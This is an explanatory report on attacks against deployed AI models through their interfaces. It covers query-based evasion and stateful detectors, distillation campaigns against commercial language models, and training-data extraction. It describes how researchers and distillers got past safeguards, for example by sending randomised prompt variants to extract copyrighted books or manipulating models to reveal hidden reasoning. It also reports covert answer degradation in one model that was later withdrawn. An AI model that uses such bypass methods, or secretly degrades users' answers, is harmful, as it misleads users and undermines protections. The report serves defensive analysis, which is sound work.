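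The operator could respond by flagging queries that are less alike, but legitimate inputs sometimes resemble one another. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved that this resemblance limits detection. In a simplified case, let M be the average distance between two legitimate inputs and τ the distance below which the detector raises an alarm. By Markov's inequality, at least a share 1 − M/τ of legitimate pairs are closer together than τ. If the operator accepts false alarms on a share f of legitimate pairs, τ can be at most M/(1 − f). Attack queries farther apart than τ escape detection.

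Spacing the queries out also makes the attacker's search less accurate, because it requires larger changes. But when Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and another detector on up to a million images, every gain in detection brought more false alarms.

### Detectors from 2024 to 2026

Newer detectors look for other signs of a search. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each query to the most similar earlier ones and examines the shape of the resulting network. An attack produces a cluster of noisy versions around one image, then another cluster around the next, so the links form an orderly tree. Links between legitimate queries are less regular. In the paper's tests, adaptive attackers succeeded 4 per cent of the time against this system, compared with 78 per cent against Blacklight. The new system's false-positive rate was 0.04 per cent, which would mean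 80 false alarms a day at the photo service.

Park and colleagues instead compare the changes between successive queries. Suppose an attacker sends three versions of an image with independent random noise u₁, u₂ and u₃. The two changes are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. In an image with thousands of pixels, independent noise patterns have nearly the same length and are nearly at right angles. Since u₂ appears in both changes with opposite signs, the cosine of the angle between them is close to −0.5. In real HSJA traffic, the cosines cluster around this value, while those for ordinary images are widely scattered. A classifier trained on these patterns detected 99.4 to 100 per cent of sequences from six attacks.

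This detector uses the last 256 values, so an attack of fewer than 100 queries would fill less than half its record. The detector also depends on the order of the queries. If an attacker spreads them across many accounts, the operator may first have to work out which queries belong together.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) addresses the false alarms that harmless lookalikes cause. Its tests mixed attack queries with 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 stills from fixed cameras, where the background hardly changes. With its default settings, Blacklight wrongly flagged an average of 31 per cent of the harmless queries in the small-image test and 42 per cent in the larger-image test. Tuning eliminated these errors, but Blacklight then caught only 67 and 54 per cent of attack queries, respectively.

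Their own system collects similar queries, then checks how the model's confidence changes across them. During an attack, each query builds on earlier answers, so the confidence tends to drift. In harmless footage, they expect it to vary without a trend. The system caught nearly all attack queries, with average false-positive rates of 0 and 6 per cent. The mixed test shuffled the camera stills, which would hide any natural drift, but a separate test with the stills in their original order produced no false alarms. If the photo service's customers sent as many lookalike images, a 6 per cent rate would still mean 12,000 wrongly flagged queries a day.

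A defence can also work without keeping any history, which avoids storing and searching customers' inputs. *Counter-Samples* (2025) proposes such a defence and reports that it withstood attacks designed to bypass it.

These results come from images, except for Feng and colleagues' tests of a detector for malware classifiers, so the bank should be cautious about relying on them. Thousands of customers may buy the same train ticket at the same price every morning, which makes payments more like camera stills than a varied photo collection. A similarity detector for the fraud model would need its own distance metric, and the bank would have to measure false alarms on its own traffic.

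### Attacks prepared on another model

In a transfer attack, the attacker searches for a misleading input on a surrogate, a model that performs a similar task, and submits only the finished input to the target. This can work because models trained for the same task often have similar decision boundaries. The surrogate may be a free download, a competitor's service with looser limits, a model the attacker trained, or a stolen copy of the target.

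In a transfer attack, N in the delay formula is zero, so throttling causes no delay at any setting, and a similarity detector has no series of inputs to find. OWASP therefore drops rate limits, detection across a series and hiding confidence scores from its list of controls for these attacks, and adds protection against model theft. Access control still helps if it keeps the attacker from submitting the final input, but a fraudster with a working card can get past it.

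The sources disagree about how often these attacks succeed. OWASP says even inputs developed on simpler surrogates tend to transfer effectively. Li, Shan and colleagues consider success rates low, especially against large models or when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. Lee and colleagues say the surrogate's training data must closely resemble the target's. That would hinder a fraudster without access to the bank's payment records. But the fraud model has only two possible answers, so any error on a fraudulent payment is the one the fraudster wants. A low success rate may also be enough. If one prepared payment in 20 gets through, a criminal with 100 stolen cards can expect five successes.

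A surrogate can also give the attacker a better starting point for a search on the target. Liu and colleagues describe such combined methods as efficient, but say their performance drops sharply when the surrogate and target have different designs. Combined methods still send queries that throttling and similarity detection can act on, though fewer than a search from scratch does.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) combined similarity detection with existing defences against transfer attacks. An operator who adopts only the detector leaves out the defences against transfer attacks.

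### Adversarial training and robust design

If the misleading input arrives ready-made, the model itself has to resist it. The best-known method is adversarial training, in which developers generate misleading inputs during training and teach the model the correct answers for them. In mathematical terms, they choose the weights θ to minimise the average of

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ no larger than ε,

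where x is a training input, y is its correct answer, L measures the model's error and ε is the largest change the developers want to defend against. The maximum represents an attacker looking for the worst permitted change, and the weights have to do well even then.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues measured how adversarial training affects accuracy. Their ordinary model classified 95.2 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 3.5 per cent under a strong attack that used its weights. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 45.8 per cent. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 87.3 per cent, which means more than two and a half times as many mistakes. Later methods have improved accuracy on both attacked and unaltered images.

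Training also takes longer. Madry and colleagues used seven steps to find each misleading image, so every training step takes roughly eight times as much computation. *AdvQDet* (2024) gives this as a reason the method is less useful for large models, whose ordinary training can already cost millions of dollars. OWASP adds that the protection may not carry over to new kinds of attack. Adversarial training can also make it easier to infer who was in the training data.

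It is hard to choose ε for a fraud model. A change of a few brightness levels has a clear meaning in a photograph, but a fraudster can switch merchants, wait until evening or split one payment into three. Training against small changes in the amount would not protect the model from these larger changes.

Developers can also add noise during training or combine several models, although OWASP warns that determined attackers can still defeat such designs. They can also give the model both the original input and a slightly distorted version, such as a compressed copy of a photograph. A large difference between the two answers suggests that someone has tuned the input precisely. This check works on a single query, so it can detect an attack developed on another model, but attackers may be able to prepare inputs that still fool the model after distortion. Giving the model only distorted inputs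 may reduce its accuracy on ordinary ones.

### Limiting what a wrong decision can trigger

The bank can also limit the harm from a misclassified payment, however the attacker found it. Suppose a fraudster has 200 stolen card numbers and a kind of payment that the model always accepts. If the fraudster can spend €2,000 a day on each card without further checks, the losses could reach €400,000 a day. If the bank instead requires confirmation on the cardholder's phone once a card's daily spending passes €100, the fraudster can take at most €20,000 a day without also defeating that check. Legitimate customers would have to confirm more payments too, so the bank would have to weigh that inconvenience against the losses it prevents.

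## Copying a commercial model through its interface

Someone copying a model through a distillation attack needs many examples of its answers, whereas a fraudster looking for a misleading payment can stop after finding one that works. The examples from a commercial language model may be replies to ordinary requests to write code or analyse data.

Distillation is also a standard training method. Developers have a large model, the teacher, answer a set of questions, then train a smaller one, the student, to give similar answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation becomes an attack when the teacher model's provider hasn't given permission, which can't be determined from a single query.

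### Recovering the parameters themselves

Early research tried to recover a model's weights exactly. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed that this is easy for simple models that return precise scores. Logistic regression, a common method for credit and fraud scoring, multiplies each of *d* inputs by a weight, adds a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a probability *p*:

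log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b.

An attacker who chooses the inputs and sees *p* gets one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns from each query, so *d* + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for all of them. Copying a fraud model of this kind with 30 inputs would take 31 queries, or about half an hour at one per minute, so throttling is of little use. Hiding the score helps more, because an attacker who sees only "approved" or "declined" has to search for the decision boundary, which takes many more queries.

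Large language models have billions of weights in many layers, and nobody can solve for them all this way. But Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The last step of such a model multiplies *h* internal numbers by a fixed table of weights to give a score for each of the tens of thousands of tokens it might produce next. These lists of scores can vary in only *h* independent ways, however long they are. By collecting more than *h* lists, the group could work out *h* and then the table, up to a change of coordinates. This cost less than $20 for two older OpenAI models. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

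Both attacks depend on detailed scores, which a provider can withhold. Distillation needs only the text of the answers, which is what customers pay for. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that distillation also bypasses the protections against weight theft in which US companies have invested heavily.

### The campaigns against US models

In February 2026, three leading US developers disclosed large-scale extraction from their models, according to Just Security. OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways round its access restrictions to harvest outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of conducting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over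 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The laboratories used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

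Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, including the three from February. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, more than nine times the February total.

Some of the labs also had other sources of data. Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies, and kept exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude. A lab that buys transcripts sends no queries for that data, so the provider can act only against the intermediary that collected it.

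The US government made its own accusations the same month in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The three agencies, which handle signals intelligence, cybersecurity and law enforcement, said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

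Neither of Anthropic's reports includes a reply from the companies it accuses. DeepSeek had denied a related accusation a year earlier. During peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model might have learned from AI-generated text on the web.

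The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, and neither Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor GPT-5 was available before August 2025. The agencies may have confused R1 with a later model or given the wrong period. Either way, the passage is weak evidence about how DeepSeek built R1.

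Anthropic's attributions rest on more specific evidence, such as network addresses, request metadata that matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff, and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic also competes with these laboratories and cites the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips, so it benefits if the campaigns look serious.

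The number of exchanges is only a rough measure of how much a rival gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* gives two reasons: answers from a strong teacher sometimes make the student worse, and using them well takes research. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Both can be true, because a laboratory with skilled researchers may gain more from one million answers than another does from ten million.

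### Why a limit on each account hardly helps

Sixteen million exchanges divided among 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which would be 22 a day if spread over a month. Many developers send more than that in a morning. But Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, an average of at least 3,400 per account.

The September report gives enough detail to calculate daily rates for four campaigns.

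| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | 13 |
| Zhipu, extraction of reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | 280 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | 860 |

A cap of 1,000 requests a day on each account would not have slowed any of these campaigns if they spread their traffic evenly. To cut Alibaba's peak by nine-tenths, the cap would need to be about 86 requests a day. A cap that low would block many people who use coding agents, which send a new request for almost every step of a task. Alibaba could also have evaded the lower cap by using 35,000 accounts instead of 3,500, just as extra accounts shorten the delay in a search for misleading inputs.

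A service-wide cap would not help much either, because it would have to be set too high. Per-account limits still have some value, since they force the attacker to obtain and manage thousands of accounts. Those accounts need email addresses, payment details and network connections, and attackers tend to reuse some of these across accounts.

### Linking the accounts

To detect a distributed campaign, the provider must work out which accounts belong together. Suppose each account in a network sends 30 requests a day. If 40 accounts use the same payment card, 60 connect through the same server, and 10 do both, software can group them into a cluster of 90 accounts that sends 2,700 requests a day. The provider can then limit the cluster's total requests or investigate it.

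Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing, which suggested that software was distributing requests among them. Providers can do this analysis only if their usage logs record the account, time and network details as well as the text. Some clues also link innocent people. For example, everyone at a university may share one network address, so a provider that bans accounts on that evidence alone could block the whole campus.

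The wording and purpose of the prompts are another signal. In the February report, one prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. A legitimate customer could well write that, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill. A detector that compares prompts across accounts resembles the Blacklight system for images, which pooled queries from all users, but it has to recognise a common template even when the tasks differ.

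NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that use their full allowance immediately, and for individual subscriptions with more usage than one person could plausibly generate. Most new customers try a few requests first, but operators of proxy services expect to lose accounts, so they try to use each one as much as possible while it lasts.

Some campaigns are visible only when several companies compare their records. If a campaign divides three million requests a day equally among a developer's own interface, two cloud platforms and an aggregator (a service that passes requests on to many models), each company sees 750,000. According to the advisory, Chinese companies have software that automatically switches routes when one is blocked, and aggregators obscure the details that identify users. A sudden stop at one company and a matching rise at another would be strong evidence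 of a single campaign, but neither company can see both. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities.

Attackers adapt to these methods too. Alibaba gave nearly 5,000 accounts disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections through home internet lines, which break many of the usual links between accounts. When Anthropic banned the accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Moonshot's forwarded requests must have been even harder to recognise from their content, because real customers had written them.

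### Restricting access to the model's reasoning

Because some campaigns will escape detection, providers also try to make each answer less useful for training. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is valuable to a distiller because it shows the student model how to reach an answer. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore show users only a summary of it.

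Even when a provider hides a model's reasoning, an attacker may be able to get the model to reveal it. The model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation, so Anthropic's interface returns that reasoning as an encrypted block, which the customer's software sends back with the next message. Distillers couldn't read the block, but the model could, and they found that changing the surrounding conversation could get it to print the block's contents. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar attack from July 2026, in which the operators manipulated the model without breaking the encryption.

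The first layer of the defences that Anthropic described in October 2026 addresses this weakness. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains that the interface now checks whether a reasoning block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the block removed and let the model continue without it. On several newer models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can have the model read it, which stops distillers from moving saved conversations to new accounts after a ban.

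The check works on a single request and doesn't require Anthropic to recognise the attacker, so using extra accounts doesn't help defeat it. But on four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, so an older account could be worth more to a distiller. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there. On its two newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the check covers all accounts.

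### Classifiers and false positives

Distillers can also ask for the reasoning directly, for example by telling the model to translate it into another language. Anthropic's second layer is a classifier that looks for such requests and blocks them. The classifier has two stages and a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent, according to 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

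Anthropic had already used two-stage screening against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the system, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. Suppose the first check adds 0.5 per cent to the compute used for each request, the second adds 20 per cent, and 2 per cent of requests reach the second. The average increase is 0.5 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.9 per cent. Anthropic reports an actual increase of about 1 per cent for its system, compared with 23.7 per cent for the previous version.

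The second stage also reduces false alarms. If the first stage wrongly flags 2 per cent of legitimate requests and the second wrongly confirms 4 per cent of those, the two together wrongly flag 0.08 per cent of legitimate requests.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a classifier blocks 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. Since Anthropic's rate is below 0.1 per cent, 1,000 is an upper limit. The consequences depend on how people use the model. Someone who asks ten questions a day would rarely notice, but an agent that sends 500 requests to complete one task would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors were independent:

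1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

The errors probably aren't independent. A teacher who asks for worked solutions, or a developer who tests how a model explains its decisions, may trigger the classifier repeatedly, while most customers never do.

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many wrongful blocks when attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attempt to extract reasoning, and the classifier catches 90 per cent of these attempts. Out of a million requests, it would block 900 of the 1,000 attempts and up to 999 of the 999,000 legitimate requests. At that upper limit, more than half of the blocked requests would be legitimate. If one request in 100 were an attack, the same classifier would block 9,000 attempts and at most 990 legitimate requests. A provider should therefore be slower to ban an account over one blocked request than to block the request itself.

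### Bans, tighter limits and charges

A distiller that can retry freely will eventually find a wording that works. Anthropic's September report describes a laboratory that sent over 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory then used the successful methods in a larger campaign.

Anthropic's third layer makes such experiments more expensive. According to 许, accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning now face tighter usage limits. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent.

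If the charge were five cents per attempt, testing 12,000 methods would cost $600, which alone would hardly deter a large company. Three million blocked requests a day, the size of Alibaba's peak, would cost $150,000 a day, which is more of a deterrent. But many fraudulent accounts run on stolen cards or access keys, so the bill may go to someone else. Legitimate customers also have to pay for requests the classifier blocks by mistake.

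Tighter limits work better here than against ordinary distillation queries. They apply to accounts that have already behaved suspiciously, so the provider can set them very low without affecting most customers. An attacker could still send each of the 12,000 trials from a different account, but would then need far more accounts to learn the same amount.

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. At Alibaba's peak rate, an account would complete about 72 exchanges in two hours. If every account lasted that long, Alibaba would need 42,000 new ones a day to maintain the same volume. Anthropic can also demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts whose holders do not provide it, which makes replacement accounts harder to get.

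OpenAI uses bans on a similar scale. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, says the company bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts in some weeks and removes whole networks at once. Removing whole networks leaves the operator fewer spare accounts, but an error in linking accounts can affect many innocent users.

### How much the defences reduced extraction

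Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that distillers now harvest around 90 to 99 per cent less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more precise version of the claim, that distillers extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. The figure therefore measures the drop in extracted reasoning text. It doesn't show that distillers collect fewer ordinary answers or that their models have become worse.

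A provider can count only the extraction it detects, so it can overstate a fall. Suppose distillers used to take 100 million tokens a day and Anthropic detected 90 million of them. If it now detects five million, it would report a fall of 94 per cent. But if the distillers also take 20 million by a new method it hasn't noticed, the total has fallen from 100 million to 25 million, or 75 per cent.

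The exchanges that remain may still be useful. A 90 per cent cut in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as the three laboratories in the February report had collected together. A 99 per cent cut would leave 1.5 million, ten times DeepSeek's total in that report. A rival could therefore get quite different results at the two ends of Anthropic's range.

Anthropic also tested how much full reasoning helps a student model. It trained one model on complete reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries, then tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The first solved 80.4 per cent and the second 71.8 per cent, a difference of 43 problems. The model trained on summaries was clearly worse, but it still solved most of the problems. Measuring how much it learned from the summaries would also require its score before distillation.

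Further training might close some of the gap. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually test students too early, because a real laboratory would continue with reinforcement learning. In this step, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They found that some defences that looked effective after distillation failed after reinforcement learning. Simple attacks, using data that current interfaces readily provide, improved students' reasoning as much as attacks that extracted the full hidden text. If this holds for the largest models, restricting access to reasoning may delay a competent rival only slightly.

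OpenAI's results are more encouraging. Its November 2026 post, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, describes a similar combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that student models trained on OpenAI's exact reasoning still did better on coding and defensive security tasks after a small amount of reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues may have trained their students for longer, or the result may depend on the task.

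OpenAI also measured how often attacks on its models extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation. The success rate fell from 54.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. At the lower rate, about 24 of 12,000 varied attempts would still succeed. An attacker who could reuse one of the successful methods would succeed more than 0.2 per cent of the time, so the provider has to find and block those methods quickly.

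### Altering answers to suspected distillers

NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, to make the stolen data less valuable. *Antidistillation sampling* is one way to do this. A language model normally chooses each next token according to a list of probabilities. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change those probabilities to favour tokens that are bad training material. In outline, the model chooses the next token *x* with a probability proportional to

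exp( log p(x) / τ + λ Δ(x) ),

where p(x) is the original probability, τ controls how random the choice is, and Δ(x) estimates how much a student would suffer from training on that token. The provider calculates Δ with a small stand-in for the student, because it can't see the attacker's model. The setting λ determines the strength of the effect. At zero, the text does not change. A higher value does more damage to the student but also moves the text further from what the teacher would normally write.

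A deliberately worsened answer may harm a wrongly flagged customer more than a block would. A blocked developer can rephrase the request or complain, but someone who receives a worsened answer may put it into a program or a medical summary without knowing that anything is wrong. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, legitimate users would receive up to 1,000 such answers for every million requests.

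Anthropic had already tried hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. They could degrade or alter answers in suspected distillation cases without telling the user, according to WinBuzzer (2026). AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic withdrew the policy within days. Flagged requests would instead go visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

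In an apology that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic said it chose hidden safeguards so that it could release the model sooner with very few false positives. It explained that attackers can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so a visible safeguard has to be robust before release, while a hidden one can be narrower.

That advantage may not last long against the largest distillers. According to the advisory, they have sophisticated systems for checking answer quality and detecting countermeasures. A laboratory that sends the same question through several accounts can compare the replies, but an ordinary customer usually has only one reply and no reason to doubt it. A visible block or a switch to a weaker model seems better unless the provider is almost certain that the account belongs to a distiller.

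### Costs to developers and providers

The restrictions on reasoning also affect customers whom no classifier has flagged. Many applications edit earlier parts of a conversation for good reasons, such as shortening a long history or changing the tools an agent can use. Their developers now have to rewrite that code or use Anthropic's replacements. Anthropic warns that removing the reasoning blocks instead can significantly increase the number of tokens the model produces, and customers pay for those tokens.

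O'Shei argues that providers should not hide the reasoning at all, because users pay for those tokens and the reasoning is often the first sign that an autonomous agent has stopped following instructions. Summaries preserve some of that warning but may omit the sentence that reveals the problem. A provider could give full access to a few customers whose identity it has checked, but those accounts would then be more attractive to attackers.

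Anthropic also lost revenue by turning distillers away. According to 许, the company calls the loss meaningful and says the traffic amounted to trillions of tokens. At $5 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $5 million. A provider that does nothing keeps that income and avoids the cost of building defences.

Distillers can respond to one model's safeguards by switching to a model with weaker ones. Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable and gave up after Anthropic's safeguards degraded its attacks. Anthropic then saw Zhipu's employees switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another US company's leading model, because they thought the safeguards on both were weaker.

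## Recovering private training data from a deployed model

A distiller wants a model's abilities. Other attackers want the data the model learned from, and they can use the same query interface to get it. In training-data extraction, they get the model to output text it memorised. The bank's assistant would be at risk if the bank fine-tuned it on old customer conversations. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on extra examples.)

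In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts how cancer patients will respond to a drug. Anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns that the person has cancer.

Extraction often takes many queries because each reply is limited in length and the attacker may not know which prompts will work. Membership inference only tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data, so one reply can be enough.

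### Personal data from ChatGPT in 2023

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) attacked gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. Ordinary prompts recovered very little training data. In the model's replies, 0.02 per cent of tokens belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens that also appeared in a nine-terabyte collection of web text. The figure was at least 0.85 per cent for a similar OpenAI model without the chat format.

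The group then found that asking the model to repeat one word endlessly could make it stop responding like a chatbot and produce unrelated text, some of it memorised. With $200 of queries, they collected over 10,000 different training passages. They also checked 15,000 replies for personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and found memorised examples in 16.9 per cent.

The sister model cost $0.002 per 1,000 output tokens, so $200 would buy 100 million tokens, or 50,000 replies of 2,000 tokens each. Under a limit of one query per minute, one account would need five weeks to collect these replies, but 100 accounts would need only about eight hours. Monitoring would have worked better, since a reply that repeats one word hundreds of times is easy to spot if staff are looking for it, though they had no reason to before the discovery.

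The attack worked only on that model, as far as the group could tell, and the attacker had little control over whose details came out. The group gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

### Whole books from production models

Later studies tried to extract particular texts. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short passage from the start of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If that worked, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book.

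Two models complied immediately. For the other two, the researchers first sent many randomly altered versions of the instruction until one got past the safeguards. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The share recovered counts only passages of at least 100 words that the model reproduced almost exactly, and the cost covers only the requests to continue.

| Model | Attempts to get past safeguards | Requests to continue | Cost | Share of book recovered |
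|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% |

Each row describes a single run with settings tuned to that model, so the table can't be used to rank the models by safety. Most of the other runs recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. As a check, the researchers tested a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it.

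Throttling would have done little to stop these attacks. At one query per minute, the 480 requests to Claude would have taken eight hours and the 52 to Grok less than one. The 5,179 attempts on GPT-4.1 would have taken three and a half days, so throttling is most useful when refusals force the attacker to try many prompts.

Those experiments are also easy to notice, because one account sends thousands of scrambled versions of the same sentence and nearly all of them fail. The requests to continue look more innocent because a novelist working with a chatbot might send the same ones, so a monitor has to examine the replies as well.

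### Filters on the output

An output filter checks a reply before the user sees it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's filter for copyrighted text sometimes returned an empty reply, but Ahmed and colleagues mostly avoided the filter by changing the settings and the wording. With Claude, shorter replies avoided refusals that longer ones had triggered. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, though it sometimes accepted an identical request after a delay. The researchers recovered more of the text when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals.

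A filter that checks each reply separately can miss a book extracted in several hundred pieces. The provider could instead track how much of each text an account has received in total. An attacker could still use a different account for each chapter, so the provider would again face the problem of linking accounts.

Filtering private data is harder in one respect, because the bank has no public list of texts to compare replies with. It could block anything formatted like an account number. It could also compare replies with the conversations used for fine-tuning, but that would require keeping those conversations searchable on the live system, where an intruder might find them. Logging the replies creates a similar risk.

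### Fine-tuning can bring memorised text back

Safety training can make a model refuse to recite a text without removing the text from its weights. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) showed this by fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. A company building a writing assistant might use the same fine-tuning, which two of the providers sold through their own interfaces.

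The group tested 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. It divided each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and requested 100 versions of each excerpt, providing only a summary. A book of 100,000 words required roughly 25,000 queries. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's replies covered an average of 7.4 per cent of a book. After fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami, the three models' replies covered an average of 48.5 per cent of books by other authors, and over 80 per cent in some cases.

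These percentages include matches as short as five words, so they are not comparable with those of Ahmed and colleagues. In the tests on other authors, matches of five to nine words made up more than three quarters of the covered text. Some results were much stronger; passages of more than 50 words, for example, covered 68.9 per cent of *Coraline*.

Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, but machine-written stories recovered far less. Liu and colleagues conclude that training on text the model has probably seen before restores its recall of other memorised text. A provider therefore can't rely on checking customers' fine-tuning files for stolen material, because public-domain novels can have the same effect. It can restrict who may fine-tune and keep its output filter running on the resulting models. Gemini's filter lowered some of the model's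 scores in these tests.

Famous books are easy to extract, and the more popular a book was, the more heavily models memorised it. A bank customer's complaint may appear in the training data only once, so the bank shouldn't assume that an attacker could recover 90 per cent of its conversations. But the 2023 results show that models can also reveal the contact details of people who are not famous.

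### Why hiding confidence scores is not enough

Membership inference exploits models' tendency to be more confident about examples they trained on. The tendency is stronger in models that have overfitted, which means they learned the quirks of the training set along with the general pattern. If a classifier returns its confidence, one query may give the attacker a useful clue about whether an example was in the training set.

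An obvious defence is to round the confidence score or return only the predicted label, such as "approved". *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, lists this as one of four types of defence and says its main advantage is simplicity. OWASP recommends hiding confidence where users don't need it, but warns that attackers can estimate it by making small changes to an input and seeing whether the answer changes.

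For a logistic regression model, which the section on copying models described, the estimate can be exact. If the model gives a record the probability p, the record's distance from the decision boundary is

distance = log(p / (1 − p)) / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector of weights. The weights are the same for every record, so a record with a higher confidence always lies farther from the boundary. An attacker who sees only labels can measure that distance by altering the record until the label changes. More complex models follow the same pattern approximately.

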